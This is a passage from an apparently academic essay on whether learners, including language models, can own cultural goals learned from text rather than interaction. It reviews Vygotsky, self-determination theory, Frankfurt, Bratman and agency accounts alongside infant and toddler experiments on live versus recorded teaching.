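On Vygotsky's account, a goal becomes the child's own when an exchange between two people has become a process within the child, as when the girl at the door takes over her mother's prompting. A process that worked just like her mother's prompting but had never been an exchange would not count, so a learner who had only read about such visits could not own the goal in this way. But taking over the other person's part is enough, so the account does not distinguish the man with the rice, who has taken over his grandmother's part completely, from a sister who feeds people because she likes to see them eat well.

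Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, deals with that distinction. *Processes of increasing medical residents’ intrinsic motivation* defines the levels of the theory's scale. In *external regulation*, people act to get a reward or satisfy someone's demand, as the girl does while her mother is in the hall. In *introjection*, they have taken in a rule without fully accepting it and follow it to avoid guilt or protect their pride, as the man with the rice does. In *identification*, they consciously value the goal. In *integration*, they have also weighed the goal against their other values and needs and reconciled them, so that, for example, a woman's hospitality no longer clashes with her dislike of insincerity. *Intrinsic motivation*, or doing something because one enjoys it, is separate from all of these. The curiosity that engineers build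 into autotelic agents is closer to intrinsic motivation, so it would not explain how such an agent could come to accept a tedious duty as its own.

How people learn a goal affects how far along the scale they get. *Facilitating Internalization* (1994) proposes that people are naturally inclined to take over the regulation of dull but important activities, and that their social surroundings influence whether they end in introjection or integration. In *Need Satisfaction and the Self-Regulation of Learning* (1996), Deci, Ryan and Williams reviewed laboratory and field studies and concluded that internalization works better when people can satisfy their needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness (a sense of connection to others). Interaction doesn't always meet these needs better than text does. A mother who shames her daughter into offering tea is interacting with her as much as one who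 gives her a reason, but is more likely to produce introjection. A novel can do little to shame its reader, who can stop reading at any time, but it can't tell her whether she is becoming a better host, and it gives her little connection to others.

Self-determination theory fits Vygotsky's theory fairly well, and Lynch drew on both for *The Cultural Internalization Scale*, which measures whether people endorse their cultural identity for internal or external reasons. Self-determination theory fits language models less well. Deci and Ryan (2000), in *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits*, describe the three needs as innate and as necessary for psychological growth and well-being, and we have no good evidence that a language model has them. If it doesn't, there is no reason to expect a supportive teacher to affect it as one affects a child.

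The scale might still describe where a model ends up. *Fear and the internalization of external regulation*, a study of mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic, puts habit at the bottom. After repeated reward and punishment, a cue triggers the behaviour, and the person needs no conscious idea of what it achieves. A sceptic would put a model trained by reinforcement there. To place it higher, we would have to know that the reasons it gives for being hospitable affect what it does, and also what it could integrate the goal with. Ryan, Deci and colleagues (2021) think of the self as what organizes and integrates a person's impulses, emotions, motives and values. A model has many tendencies, but it is unclear whether anything in it organizes and integrates them.

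Philosophers of autonomy have mostly asked how a person's present motives fit together. Harry Frankfurt began from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. One addict wants the drug but wishes this desire did not move him, while another is content to be moved by it. When both take the drug, Frankfurt says, only the second is doing what he really wants. The man with the rice resembles the first addict if he wants to be rid of the urge to insist, and the second if he is glad of it. Frankfurt thought it made no difference how someone came to have a desire or to endorse it.

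The usual objection is that a desire about a desire is only one more desire. The man's approval of his own insistence may come from his grandmother too, so it is unclear why it should represent where he stands. Michael Bratman answers with plans and policies. People settle some things in advance and then reason within those decisions, so someone who is having guests on Friday buys rice on Thursday and turns down a cinema ticket. A policy is a standing plan, such as always counting a guest's comfort as a reason and never counting one's own embarrassment. Bratman thinks that policies like this represent where people stand because they keep their conduct coherent over the years. Neither philosopher's account requires a teacher, so a policy someone adopts after reading a novel is as much hers as one she adopts at her mother's table.

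By Bratman's standard, a language model is an odd case. It can make a plan and keep to it through a long task. Its weights give it steady tendencies across millions of conversations, but it never settled on those tendencies, and a resolution it makes in one conversation usually doesn't carry over to the next. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) compares GPT to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and directs himself with notes and photographs. He has written policies, but he has to trust that he adopted them.

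Frankfurt's account ignores how a person came by a desire, so if a hypnotist planted both a desire and the wish to have it, the victim would count as owning the desire. Some philosophers, including John Christman, therefore add that the person must be able to consider honestly how she came by the goal without rejecting the goal. This condition makes the way she learned the goal matter, but it doesn't favour either text or interaction. It rules out goals learned from a propaganda leaflet or a manipulative uncle, and allows those learned from a frank book or aunt.

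### Supplying one's own guidance

Colas and colleagues' account of autonomy follows Vygotsky closely. Most artificial agents that use language need someone to keep supplying it. An agent that sorts blocks when told to, for example, does nothing without the instruction, and Colas and colleagues say such agents can't be considered autonomous. An agent becomes autonomous when it learns to produce for itself the kind of language that others used to give it. In effect, it builds a model of its social partners and consults it when they are away.

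They found four versions of this in existing work. Some agents describe what they are doing, as a caretaker would. Others break a task into steps, others generate explanations, and others propose goals. For instance, a system called IMAGINE proposes goals by recombining descriptions of goals it already knows, so an agent that had heard about feeding cats and watering plants might propose feeding a plant.

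By this standard the man with the rice is autonomous, since he now supplies his grandmother's half of the exchange. Colas and colleagues recognize part of the problem, noting that the goals IMAGINE invents reuse the categories of the people who described the earlier ones, and so carry a culture's biases. Elsewhere they argue that agents should also learn to think critically, as children do at school, and that because agents have bodies, they can run experiments to test what they have been told. Agents should then be able to edit their model of the culture and argue about it with others. An agent that did all this would come much closer to autonomy in the sense of being able to keep, revise or drop a goal.

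Colas and colleagues are also cautious about how much an agent can learn from text. They accept that exposure to structured language gives artificial agents new abilities, such as generalizing to unfamiliar instructions. But for cooperative thinking, moral identity and social norms, they write that "mere exposure to culture might not be sufficient" to produce truly autonomous social learners. They suggest first building certain abilities into the agent, such as *joint intentionality*, the capacity to treat a goal as "ours" and to keep track of one's partner's share in it. If they are right, an agent without this capacity could talk with people for years and still not learn what a child would from the same conversations.

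Internalization of the kind Vygotsky described may need very little interaction. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) describes agents that imitate varied human behaviour so that they can work alongside people. A vision-language model, which handles pictures as well as text, watches short clips of recorded behaviour and writes the inner thoughts that might go with each. A second network then learns to generate a compressed version of these thoughts from the behaviour alone, and when the agent acts it has to produce its own. Vygotsky's theory inspired this training procedure, and the paper calls the written commentary "scaffolding", Bruner's word for a caretaker's help. But the commentary described recordings and did not respond to anything the learner did. The agent meets the standard of generating its own guidance, although no one has ever corrected it in the way the girl's mother corrected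 her.

### Playing both parts

This suggests a strong argument that learning from text could be enough. Suppose the girl learns from her mother how to supply both halves of their exchange. A language model has read many exchanges between tutors and pupils, and it can write either half. It does something similar when it reasons in writing before it answers, so on this view it shouldn't matter that it never interacted with a tutor.

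The best evidence for this reply concerns *reasoning models*, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before answering. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary chat models from the same families on 8,262 problems. Another model marked where the reasoning resembled a conversation. After controlling for length, DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its chat counterpart to ask a question and answer it, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective. When rewriting a sentence, it wrote objections to its own suggestions, such as "Wait, that's not a word." These exchanges were more common on harder problems, much as the children Vygotsky studied talked to themselves more when their pencils were missing.

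The talk also seems to help the models reason. When Kim and colleagues strengthened an internal feature linked to expressions of surprise in conversation, a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 became more accurate. They also trained two small models by reinforcement learning on tasks that included an arithmetic game, rewarding only correct answers in the right format. The models began to question themselves and change perspective without being rewarded for it. Models that had first practised on dialogue-like reasoning improved faster than those that had practised on monologues, especially early in training. *The Interfunctional Relationship Between Theory of Mind and Private Speech*, a study of preschoolers, found that children who mostly talked to others did worse on a planning puzzle than children who mostly muttered inaudibly, but the difference was borderline and most of the other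 comparisons showed no clear difference. Researchers can't control a child's private speech as precisely as a model's internal features, so the evidence from models is better on this narrow point.

It is less clear that the conversation has two parties. Someone who writes "Wait, that's not a word" may just be checking her work, and dialogues may be better practice material than monologues because they contain more checking. The tasks were also mostly problems with right answers, where the goal came from outside, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model could come to care about a guest by talking to itself. Vygotsky's own evidence has the same gap.

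Even if the resemblance in function is real, a difference in origin remains. Wallis cites Vygotsky's claim that thought and speech have separate roots. A baby wants things and solves small problems before it can talk, and it babbles and calls before its sounds express any thought. At a certain point the two join, and the child begins to think in words. Wallis considers a language model's ability to complete text a good model of primitive thinking, and holds that someone has to teach the model to think with symbols. When the girl mutters "ask her again", the words attach to a wish she already had, to please her mother or the neighbour. A model that writes the same words after pretraining alone is continuing a familiar kind of text, which can fairly be called imitation.

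A mother's help is valuable partly because it fits her own child's mistakes, whereas the tutors a model has read about were correcting other pupils. Reinforcement learning complicates this contrast, because rewarding correct answers strengthens whichever of the tutors' remarks catch the errors this particular model tends to make. The model is then a pupil of sorts, since it tries, fails and changes. But it changes in response to a score, and the tutoring remarks in its reasoning came from people who never taught it. I would call the result a working substitute for private speech, like the habit of someone who learned from a film to count under her breath and found that it helped.

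*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) compares models' inner monologues to what people report when they reflect on their beliefs and goals. If the comparison holds, a model could use its reasoning to reconsider a goal. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers also finds written reasoning at least analogous to thinking out loud, because each step affects what follows. But he cites 2023 research suggesting that models' chains of thought often misstate why they gave an answer. People misreport their reasons too, and this hardly matters in arithmetic, where a sum is right or wrong regardless of the explanation. But it matters a great deal for whether a goal is the model's own. If a model writes that it has thought the custom over and stands by it, but writing this has no influence on how it treats the next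 guest, it hasn't endorsed the custom in Frankfurt's sense.

### The bookbinder's apprentice

Human readers seem to show that text can be enough for someone to make a culture's goal their own. Michael Faraday had little schooling, and as an apprentice to a London bookbinder he read Jane Marcet's introduction to chemistry, written as conversations between a teacher and two girls. He tried the experiments he could afford, found that the book was right, and many years later named it as the foundation of his chemistry. He soon began going to lectures, so he didn't learn from text alone. But if he had lived far from any lecture hall and had decided to become a chemist only from reading books, it seems the goal would still have been his own.

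The defender of text will say that this goal would be entirely his. He would endorse it, arrange his evenings and savings around it, and be free to give it up. Nobody pressed it on him, whereas most people had hospitality pressed on them. A critic will reply that the people who brought him up had already taught him to talk, to read and to keep at a task. He could put himself in the place of the girls asking questions in Marcet's book because he had been a pupil himself. Colas and colleagues call books "a thousand virtual social partners", and the critic can accept the phrase but add that only someone who has had real partners can treat a book as one. Collins's argument about what children learn at home before they can read supports the critic.

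Some evidence about small children supports the critic. In *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation* (2024), the psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that children learn to weigh different views of a thing by coordinating with other people, and later turn this into an inner dialogue. He cites an experiment in which children chose where they thought the best food was and were then given reason to doubt their choice. When the doubt came from new physical evidence, five-year-olds went back to check but three-year-olds didn't. When another child picked a different place, three-year-olds checked too, but apes didn't when another ape chose differently. Tomasello concludes that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would never learn to take different perspectives and combine them. The experiment shows that disagreement with a person is a good way to get a young child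 to reconsider, but not that the disagreement has to be part of an exchange, since the other child only indicated a choice.

Faraday's father was a blacksmith, and nobody at home wanted to be a chemist. If his upbringing gave him the ability to adopt goals but not this goal, the critic too must concede that a person can own a cultural goal without having acquired it through interaction with others. Vygotsky's principle would then apply to the ability, not to every goal that someone later acquires with it. The critic also has to say what the ability consists of. If it consists of questioning a claim, comparing views and sticking to a decision, it is fair to ask whether a model has it, and the fact that the model was never a child does not settle the question.

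In return, the defender has to concede that Faraday is not evidence about a learner that begins with text. Every human reader was around other people before learning to read, so no human reader can show what reading does by itself. Language models are the first learners to start with text, and using human readers as evidence about them would be circular.

Even in the imaginary version, where no person responded to him, Faraday did more than read. He mixed the chemicals and saw whether they did what the book predicted. A chemist can make a lot of progress this way, but someone who took up hospitality from books would need a guest to try it with.

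### Whether there is an agent to own the goal

All these accounts assume someone who could own a goal. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use "agency" to mean the capacity to act on the world and on, or with, other agents, and they think AI systems have some degree of it. Tomasello requires more of an agent, as do Barandiaran and Almendros.

Tomasello describes an agent as a feedback control system that has a goal, perceives the current situation, acts to reduce the difference and checks the result. His examples include thermostats and self-driving cars, so he does not rule out artificial agents. He contrasts these systems with behaviour that a stimulus triggers directly, such as swallowing. People have further tiers of control above the basic loop. From about nine to twelve months, children can compare possible actions before choosing one, and from three or four years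 they can monitor and revise their own thinking. In *Agency and Intentionality* (2025) he adds that humans also evolved to form agencies together, and that human culture results from this.

A language model that receives a prompt, produces an answer and stops has no such loop. It lacks the organization that Tomasello ascribes to agents, even though it can discuss its own thinking fluently. In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025), he recommends that people who want more human-like AI study how this organization evolved in stages along the animal lineage leading to humans.

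Models that work with tools act, observe the result and act again. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) grants this but points out that they are built in the opposite order from brains. Brains evolved to control a body and learned to predict as a by-product, whereas developers train a language model to predict text and then add control through the software around it. The connection between the model and that software can become a bottleneck.

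A goal can control a system's behaviour wherever the goal came from. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested how well GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, could navigate a grid. The model's performance varied with the difficulty of the route but not with irrelevant changes to the grid. It also managed tasks with intermediate goals, although objects that only looked like goals sometimes distracted it, and its internal states were consistent with pursuing a goal. The setting is simple and somebody else set the goal, but "stimulus-driven" describes the behaviour poorly. *Interrogating artificial agency* recommends judging such cases by architecture and behaviour together, and here the two give different impressions.

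Barandiaran and Almendros require three things of an autonomous agent. Like Cuffari and colleagues, they hold that it must keep itself in existence (*individuality*) and have norms of its own (*normativity*). It must also be the source of its interactions with the environment (*interactional asymmetry*). A hospital patient whom a nurse turns over in bed, for example, is not the source of that movement. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three requirements. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model fails the first two and meets the third only in part, when the software around it lets it write its own next instructions.

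They see a model as an automaton that can converse, a "library-that-talks". Its behaviour is *purpose-structured*, because it learned from texts that people wrote for a purpose, and *purpose-bounded*, because later training keeps it within limits that people find sensible. In their view, the model still doesn't care whether it succeeds, and training it to think aloud gives its work more purposeful structure without making it care. A model playing the host would then show the form of hospitality because it learned from texts that record how many hosts behaved.

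Two of their supporting points are now weaker. They write that a model never realizes it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it, but DeepSeek-R1 objected to its own wording unprompted. They also write that a model's own activity doesn't affect it. This is true of ordinary use, but in reinforcement learning the model's own attempts reshape it. Their strongest point, that somebody else decides which attempts count as good, still holds.

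Even so, their test answers a different question from Frankfurt's. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) separates regulating oneself from being authentic, and gives single-celled organisms as an example of self-regulation without authenticity. How such an organism reacts to light depends on its kind, not on individual learning. A bacterium is therefore an agent for Barandiaran and Almendros, but it could never make a culture's goal its own. A model might be able to examine a custom, adopt it for reasons and work out what follows from it, yet have no stake of its own in how things turn out. Whether it could own a goal depends on whether a goal needs someone to whom it matters, and the accounts of Frankfurt and Bratman take such a person for granted.

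### Where the route matters

Of these accounts, only Vygotsky's makes how a person learned a goal part of what it means for the goal to be their own. Even on his account, Faraday's case makes it hard to claim more than that the learner's general capacities began in interaction with other people. A Vygotskian who does claim more makes the claim true by definition, so no experiment could count against it.

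Deci and Ryan make a causal claim about how people come to integrate a goal. People could in principle do so by reading, and some probably do, but the way others treat them makes it more or less likely. Tomasello's claim about perspective-taking is also causal, as is Colas and colleagues' doubt about exposure to culture, since they ultimately require an agent that can guide itself. Researchers can test such claims by teaching children the same thing in person and by recording, then comparing what the children do with it afterwards.

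Frankfurt and Bratman care only about how the learner ends up organized, and so do Barandiaran and Almendros, although they have a very different organization in mind. If learning from text gave a learner stable policies that it could examine and change, Bratman would have no grounds for saying that its goals belonged to the authors it had read. Barandiaran and Almendros would still object, but they would object just as much to a model that had learned everything in conversation.

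## Laboratory experiments on live, recorded and overheard teaching

### Twelve sessions of Mandarin

Most experiments that compare live with recorded teaching deal with language, and the best known deals with speech sounds. At six months, babies can tell apart consonants from languages they have never heard. By their first birthday they have lost much of this ability, but have become better at distinguishing the sounds of the language around them. In *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003) tested whether a few hours of a foreign language could reverse the loss, and whether the speaker had to be in the room.

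Thirty-two American babies who heard only English at home, aged 9.3 months on average, took part in the experiment. Half were assigned at random to Mandarin sessions and half to English ones. Each baby came to the laboratory twelve times over four weeks. For 25 minutes a native speaker read picture books aloud and played with toys, while the babies sat on a blanket about a metre away, alone or with one or two others. The speakers looked the babies in the eye and called them by name. Ten babies in the Mandarin group and eleven in the English group completed the sessions and the test.

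The test used two Mandarin syllables, roughly "chee" and "shee", whose consonants English doesn't have. A loudspeaker repeated one syllable and sometimes switched to the other, and the babies had learned that turning their heads at a switch made a toy bear bang its drum. The Mandarin group scored 65.7% and the English group 56.7%, where guessing would give 50%. After five hours of Mandarin, the American babies did about as well as babies in Taiwan who had heard it all their lives. Babies tested as late as 12 days after their last session did no worse than those tested sooner.

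Another 32 babies of the same age then got the Mandarin sessions on DVD. The recordings showed the same four speakers using the same books and toys, filmed from where a baby would have sat. Sixteen babies saw and heard the recordings, and 15 of them completed the experiment. The other 16 only heard the recordings, and 13 completed it. Neither group did significantly better than the babies who had heard only English, and both did worse than the live Mandarin group.

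The recordings contained more Mandarin than the live sessions (an average of 49,866 syllables against 33,120), so a shortage of speech can't explain why the babies didn't learn from them. The evidence that inattention explains it is mixed. An observer rated the babies' attention from 1 to 5, and the averages were 3.53 for live Mandarin, 2.79 for video and 1.48 for sound alone. But the babies who watched video learned no more than those who only heard the sound, though they attended much more closely.

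Kuhl and colleagues assigned babies at random within each experiment but not between live and recorded teaching, which weakens the comparison. Six of the 16 babies in the live Mandarin group dropped out, compared with four of 32 in the recorded experiment, so those who stayed in the live group may have been easier to engage. The live sessions also differed from the recorded ones in several ways, since a speaker in the room can use a baby's name, wait for the baby to look up and follow its gaze to the toy train.

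Even if live teaching caused the difference, the recordings still contained the information. Kuhl and colleagues cite computer modelling tests in which programs learned phonetic categories better from the exaggerated speech that adults use with babies than from ordinary adult speech. A program can evidently find the categories in the sound alone. The babies seem to have needed a person in order to take the sounds in, and Kuhl later asked, in *Is speech learning 'gated' by social brain*, whether the social brain acts as a gate for speech. A language model has no such gate, because pretraining adjusts it to every piece of text it receives. The Mandarin experiment is therefore weak evidence that a different kind of learner couldn't learn the same thing from records, though it is good evidence about babies.

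### A reply at the right moment

A speaker in the room gives a baby company as well as replies. In *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning* (2008), Goldstein and Schwade kept mothers present and varied the timing of their replies. They asked mothers of babies aged nine and a half months to speak either in response to their babies' babbling or at unrelated moments. Some mothers used a full vowel and others a word that alternated consonants and vowels, according to Terrace, Bigelow and Beebe's *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* (2022).

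The babies whose mothers spoke in response to them changed their babbling within the session. Those who heard full vowels produced more full vowels, and those who heard words produced more syllables that joined a consonant to a vowel. They picked up the pattern but used their own sounds rather than copying their mothers'. The babies whose mothers spoke at unrelated moments did not change their babbling in this way. Terrace and colleagues note that the babies could probably make all these sounds beforehand, so the replies seem to have affected which ones they used. This experiment tests contingent response better than the Mandarin experiment does, because every baby had its own mother there and heard her speak.

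Goldstein's team at Cornell University has tried to separate the effect of a contingent reply from the effect of getting it from someone who cares about the baby, as a mother does. *Responding to babble helps to drive baby language learning*, an article in The Sector, describes the study. More than 60 babies, aged seven and eight months, played near either a stranger or a remote-controlled car. In some sessions the car rolled forward and made a vowel sound when the baby babbled, about as often as a parent would have responded. In others it did the same things at random. After ten minutes the car or the stranger stopped responding. All the groups became more vocal, but the babies whose car had been responding to their babbling reacted most strongly. They grabbed it, moved it and, in Goldstein's words, "babbled like crazy at it."

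Goldstein concludes that babies may need nothing more elaborate at birth than a "contingency detector", and that the people around them supply the rest. Consistent with this, six-month-olds in *Did I just do that?* learned within five minutes, with no adult to teach them, that their own voices made coloured shapes appear and grow on a tablet.

These results challenge the idea that a learner needs a partner who assumes the learner means something, since a car, unlike Grandad when Amara says "duck", has no idea what the baby wants. But the babies learned from the car only that it would respond. Nothing in the report of the study suggests that they learned new sounds from it, let alone what a sound was for. Goldstein thinks the experiment would probably fail with two-year-olds, who have had time to find out what cars are.

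Contingency may also matter for autonomy. *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption* (2026) discusses the proposal that caregivers who respond promptly give babies their first experience of causing something. If that is right, a child needs such exchanges to see herself as someone who can make decisions, including whether to keep a custom. But the experiments with the car and the tablet suggest that a responsive machine could also provide some of this experience.

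### On screen but responsive

In an experiment with 36 toddlers aged 24 to 30 months, Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff tested whether children learn verbs over video chat, where the person on the screen can respond to them. *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* describes the procedure. The experimenter taught four invented verbs by doing an action and naming it, for example "I'm meeping this toy" while turning it. Some toddlers met her in person and others by video chat, and she first played with both groups and used their names. The rest watched a recording of her video chat with another child. Afterwards, all the toddlers saw two clips side by side and heard "Where is meeping?" Those who had used video chat learned the verbs as well as those who had met her in person, but those who had watched the recording did not learn them.

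The recording, though, showed a woman responding to somebody else, so the viewer heard her answer remarks he hadn't made. This is a sensible way to keep her words the same while removing the contingency, but such a recording may be harder to learn from than a film made for viewers.

Another experiment casts doubt on the result itself. *Let's Chat* (Troseth, Strouse and colleagues, 2018) tested 176 toddlers, aged 24 and 30 months, with a speaker who was either in the room or on a screen, and who either engaged with the child or smiled at scripted moments. Children of both ages learned a new word from the responsive speaker in the room. The 30-month-olds also learned it from the unresponsive speaker in the room. Neither age group learned it from a speaker on a screen, even a responsive one.

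The two experiments suggest that contingency often helps toddlers, but that its effect depends on the task and on whether the toddlers share a situation with the speaker. The larger experiment gives less support for a benefit from contingency and, unlike the Roseberry team's design, separates presence from responsiveness.

Even a companion who has nothing to teach can help a learner. UConn Today's *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (2018) reports an experiment by Lytle, Garcia-Sierra and Kuhl in which 31 nine-month-olds started language videos by touching a screen, some alone and others with another baby. Brain recordings showed a more mature response to the new speech sounds in the babies who had a partner, and the response was better the more often a baby had a new partner. Differences in viewing time, number of videos or how often the babies touched the screen did not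 account for this.

Kuhl's explanation is that a partner makes a baby more alert, and that alert babies learn more. It doesn't involve correction, imitation or scaffolding. The babies who watched alone also showed signs of learning, though less mature ones. They may have learned because they controlled the screen. Kuhl and colleagues had already mentioned a parallel in zebra finches. Young finches ordinarily need to interact with a tutor to learn its song, but they also learn from recordings if they can play them by pressing a key. The key press plays the song, but the song never changes in response to how well the finch sings. The experiments therefore support the idea that the learner's own action influences learning separately from the partner's reply.

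### Recordings and other people's conversations

Babies sometimes learn from recordings, even though recordings can't respond to them. Hannon and Trehub had parents play a CD of music with foreign rhythms at home, and their 12-month-olds regained a sensitivity to such rhythms that babies of that age usually lack. Friendly, Rendall and Trainor (2013), in *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception*, point out that the parents were told to carry on with their usual routines, so some may have played with their babies while the music was on. But the parents were also told not to draw attention to the music, so they were at least not teaching it.

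Friendly and colleagues cite a similar result for faces. Babies of eight to ten months regained the ability to tell apart faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos in which women introduced themselves by name. In Friendly and colleagues' own experiment, 24 babies spent two weeks with a picture book and a CD about a family of monkeys, and at 12 months they could tell real monkeys' voices apart much better than babies without this training. This doesn't clearly show that babies can learn passively, because the parents turned the pages and tried to keep their babies interested.

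Kuhl and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why a CD worked for rhythm but a DVD failed for Mandarin. Other researchers had found that babies could learn from sound alone when the sounds were few and simple. The babies in the Mandarin study had to pick out two syllables among tens of thousands, spoken by four people. Perhaps having a person in the room helps most when the thing to learn is hard to pick out.

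Another experiment that Friendly and colleagues describe fits this explanation. Parents showed their babies pictures of monkeys while the babies were between six and nine months old. Some gave each monkey its own name, such as Dario or Flora, some called every one "monkey", and some said nothing. Only the babies who had heard individual names could still tell new monkeys apart at nine months. A parent who says "monkey" each time interacts as much as one who says "Flora", but gives the baby no reason to look for differences. If this is how live teaching usually helps, a good record could give some of the same help by naming things well. For example, a book about hospitality could tell its reader to notice whether a guest has stopped eating.

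Akhtar, Jipson and Callanan reported in 2001 that children of two and a half learned new object names and verbs as well when they overheard an adult using them with someone else as when the adult spoke to them. Children just over two also learned object names by overhearing, but the results for verbs were less clear. The overhearing children weren't addressed and received no replies, but they could see the speakers and the things being discussed. The study shows that two-year-olds can learn words without being addressed, but not that they could learn them as well from a transcript.

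How well children learn from video compared with live demonstration doesn't improve steadily with age. According to *Effects of screen exposure on young children's cognitive development*, six-month-olds imitate an action as often after seeing it on video as after seeing it live, but by 12 months they need twice as many demonstrations on video. Psychologists call this gap the *video deficit*. Strouse and Samson's 2021 meta-analysis of 59 reports on children up to age six put it at about half a standard deviation and found that it shrank with age. For imitation, *2-Year-Olds Learning From 2D Media With and Without Parental Support* gives their estimate as 0.58 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.76).

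Help from a parent reduces the gap but doesn't close it. In the same paper on two-year-olds, children watched demonstrations on a tablet with their parents' support. They still did 0.74 standard deviations worse than a comparison group of 93 children who had seen the demonstrations live, even though the tablet showed each action three times and the live demonstrator only twice. The parents and children could interact with each other, but the recording could not adapt to either of them.

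The deficit in learning from video is often gone by the age of three. *Exposure to Language in Video and its Impact on Linguistic Development*, a review of research on children between 3 and 11, cites an experiment in which children over 36 months learned verbs from video alone, whereas younger ones needed a live person as well. *Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading* found that reading a story to children by pseudo-contingent video, a recording in which the reader spoke as if the child could answer, worked as well as reading it in person or over video chat, where the reader could respond.

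Adults show little sign of performing worse after recorded teaching than after live teaching. Yusa, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning*, taught Japanese Sign Language to 46 Japanese adults in ten 80-minute classes. A deaf signer taught 22 of them in person, while the other 24 watched recordings of the same classes. The two groups then judged equally well whether sentences followed a rule about possessives that nobody had explained to them. Brain scans showed more activity after live teaching in a region involved in processing grammar. Yusa and colleagues conclude that interaction is necessary for learning a second language, but the group that watched recordings learned the rule equally well, so the scans support at most a difference in how the brain handles it. *I'm Doing Better on My Own* even reports that social conditions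 can hinder adults' vocabulary learning.

Children may mature into learning from recordings, or they may learn how to do it, partly from people. The paper on story reading mentions evidence that three- and five-year-olds who already know the programme *Blue's Clues* are more willing to answer its characters' questions, and that toddlers who use more interactive media learn better from media in general. This would fit the view of the critic in the argument about Faraday, who thinks that someone must have had real partners before a book can serve as one. Experiments that only compare age groups can't separate this kind of learning from maturation, because older children have both more developed brains and more years of conversation.

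### Rules that nobody taught

Telling two syllables apart is a skill, and it relates to goals only in that words have a correct pronunciation. Rules about how to act are closer to cultural goals, and children learn some of them with very little help.

In earlier studies, children had treated an unfamiliar action as the correct one after an adult introduced it with words such as "this is the way it goes". In a 2011 experiment by Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, three-year-olds saw an adult perform an action without such language. The adult either demonstrated it for the child, as a teacher would, or did not, and performed it either as something familiar or as if making it up on the spot. When somebody else then acted differently, the children treated this as a mistake if the adult had seemed familiar with the action. Whether the adult had demonstrated it for them made no difference.

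In 2016 Schmidt, Butler, Heinz and Tomasello found that three-year-olds inferred a rule even when an adult had done nothing, in words or manner, to suggest one, and that the children enforced it on others who "broke" it.

These are the strongest laboratory results in favour of learning by watching. The children received no instruction, correction or reward for the action, yet they learned a rule and applied it to other people without being asked. Seeing a live adult handle real objects gave them more than a text would have. But the adult's actions didn't depend on what the child had just done, so the children can't have learned the rule from contingent responses.

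Children's readiness to find rules is also a problem, because most of what adults do doesn't follow any. Suppose the girl sees her uncle drink his tea through a sugar lump held between his teeth, and the next day she scolds her brother for stirring his sugar in. Her mother can correct her in a few seconds by telling her that either way is fine. The girl could also find out by watching more uncles, but that takes longer and can mislead her if they all happen to drink their tea the same way. Interaction may therefore help more with discarding wrong standards than with acquiring new ones.

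It is also unclear how far a child who objects to a mistake has adopted the standard as her own. Correcting someone else is different from following the rule when that means giving something up. The actions in these experiments were arbitrary, so the children had no reason to care about them beyond believing that this was how people did them. That belief could produce either the grandson who presses rice on his guests out of guilt or the sister who enjoys feeding people, and researchers can't tell which from a brief session with a few toys.

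### A dull task and three ways of presenting it

Deci and colleagues tried to distinguish them in the experiment behind their 1994 paper *Facilitating Internalization*. Students did the dull task of pressing a key whenever a dot of light appeared on a computer screen. The experimenter presented the task in eight versions, each including or leaving out three elements: a reason for doing it (it could teach students something about their own concentration), an acknowledgement that they might find it boring, and wording that stressed choice rather than what they should or must do.

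Afterwards the students had time alone in which they could continue the task or do something else. Those who had received more of the three kinds of support tended to continue longer. Among students who had received two or three kinds, the ones who continued longest tended to say that they enjoyed the task, thought it useful and felt free to choose it. Among those who had received one or none, the ones who continued longest tended to say they felt worse about it. Deci and colleagues took the first pattern as a sign of integration and the second as a sign of introjection.

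This experiment comes closer than the others to testing whether people internalize a goal, because it measured what they did when nobody was prompting or rewarding them. Counting whether they carried on isn't enough, though, because a student who continued out of guilt could press the key as often as one who had come to see the point of the task.

But the experiment didn't compare interaction with text, since every student dealt with an experimenter. The three kinds of support came in prepared wording that didn't depend on what the student said. A letter could also give a reason, admit that the job was boring and leave the decision to the reader, perhaps better than an impatient mother would. But its writer couldn't tell whether a particular reader thought the reason was a bad one. Researchers could test whether that matters by giving some people the reasons in writing and others the same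 reasons from a person they can argue with.

The experimenters had also made up the task, and the students could forget it as soon as they left. Persisting for a few minutes is very different from keeping a fast every year, and the test used the same room and task, not a new situation. Nearly all the experiments here are limited by their short duration. Goldstein's babies changed their babbling in one visit, and even the Mandarin sessions totaled only about five hours, which is hardly enough time to measure the value of a lasting relationship.

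Most importantly, these children lived with their families, so their success with recordings is no better evidence than Faraday's of how someone would learn without having interacted with others before. Researchers could not ethically raise a child on recordings to find out.

Yusa and colleagues mention research on hearing children of deaf parents who tried, without success, to teach them spoken English through television. This was a much more serious trial than five hours of DVDs, and it counts against television as a way to learn a first spoken language. But the children had nobody to reply to them in English and nobody to point at the screen and say which things the words were about, so the result doesn't show which of these mattered.

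## Observing how children take on values at home and in their communities

Families pass on their values over years, far longer than the minutes or hours of a laboratory session. Some psychologists and anthropologists therefore observe children's ordinary upbringing at home, at work beside their elders, or in a laboratory that looks like a living room. They have much less control than an experimenter, but they can study a lasting relationship and sometimes see what a child does after the parent has left the room.

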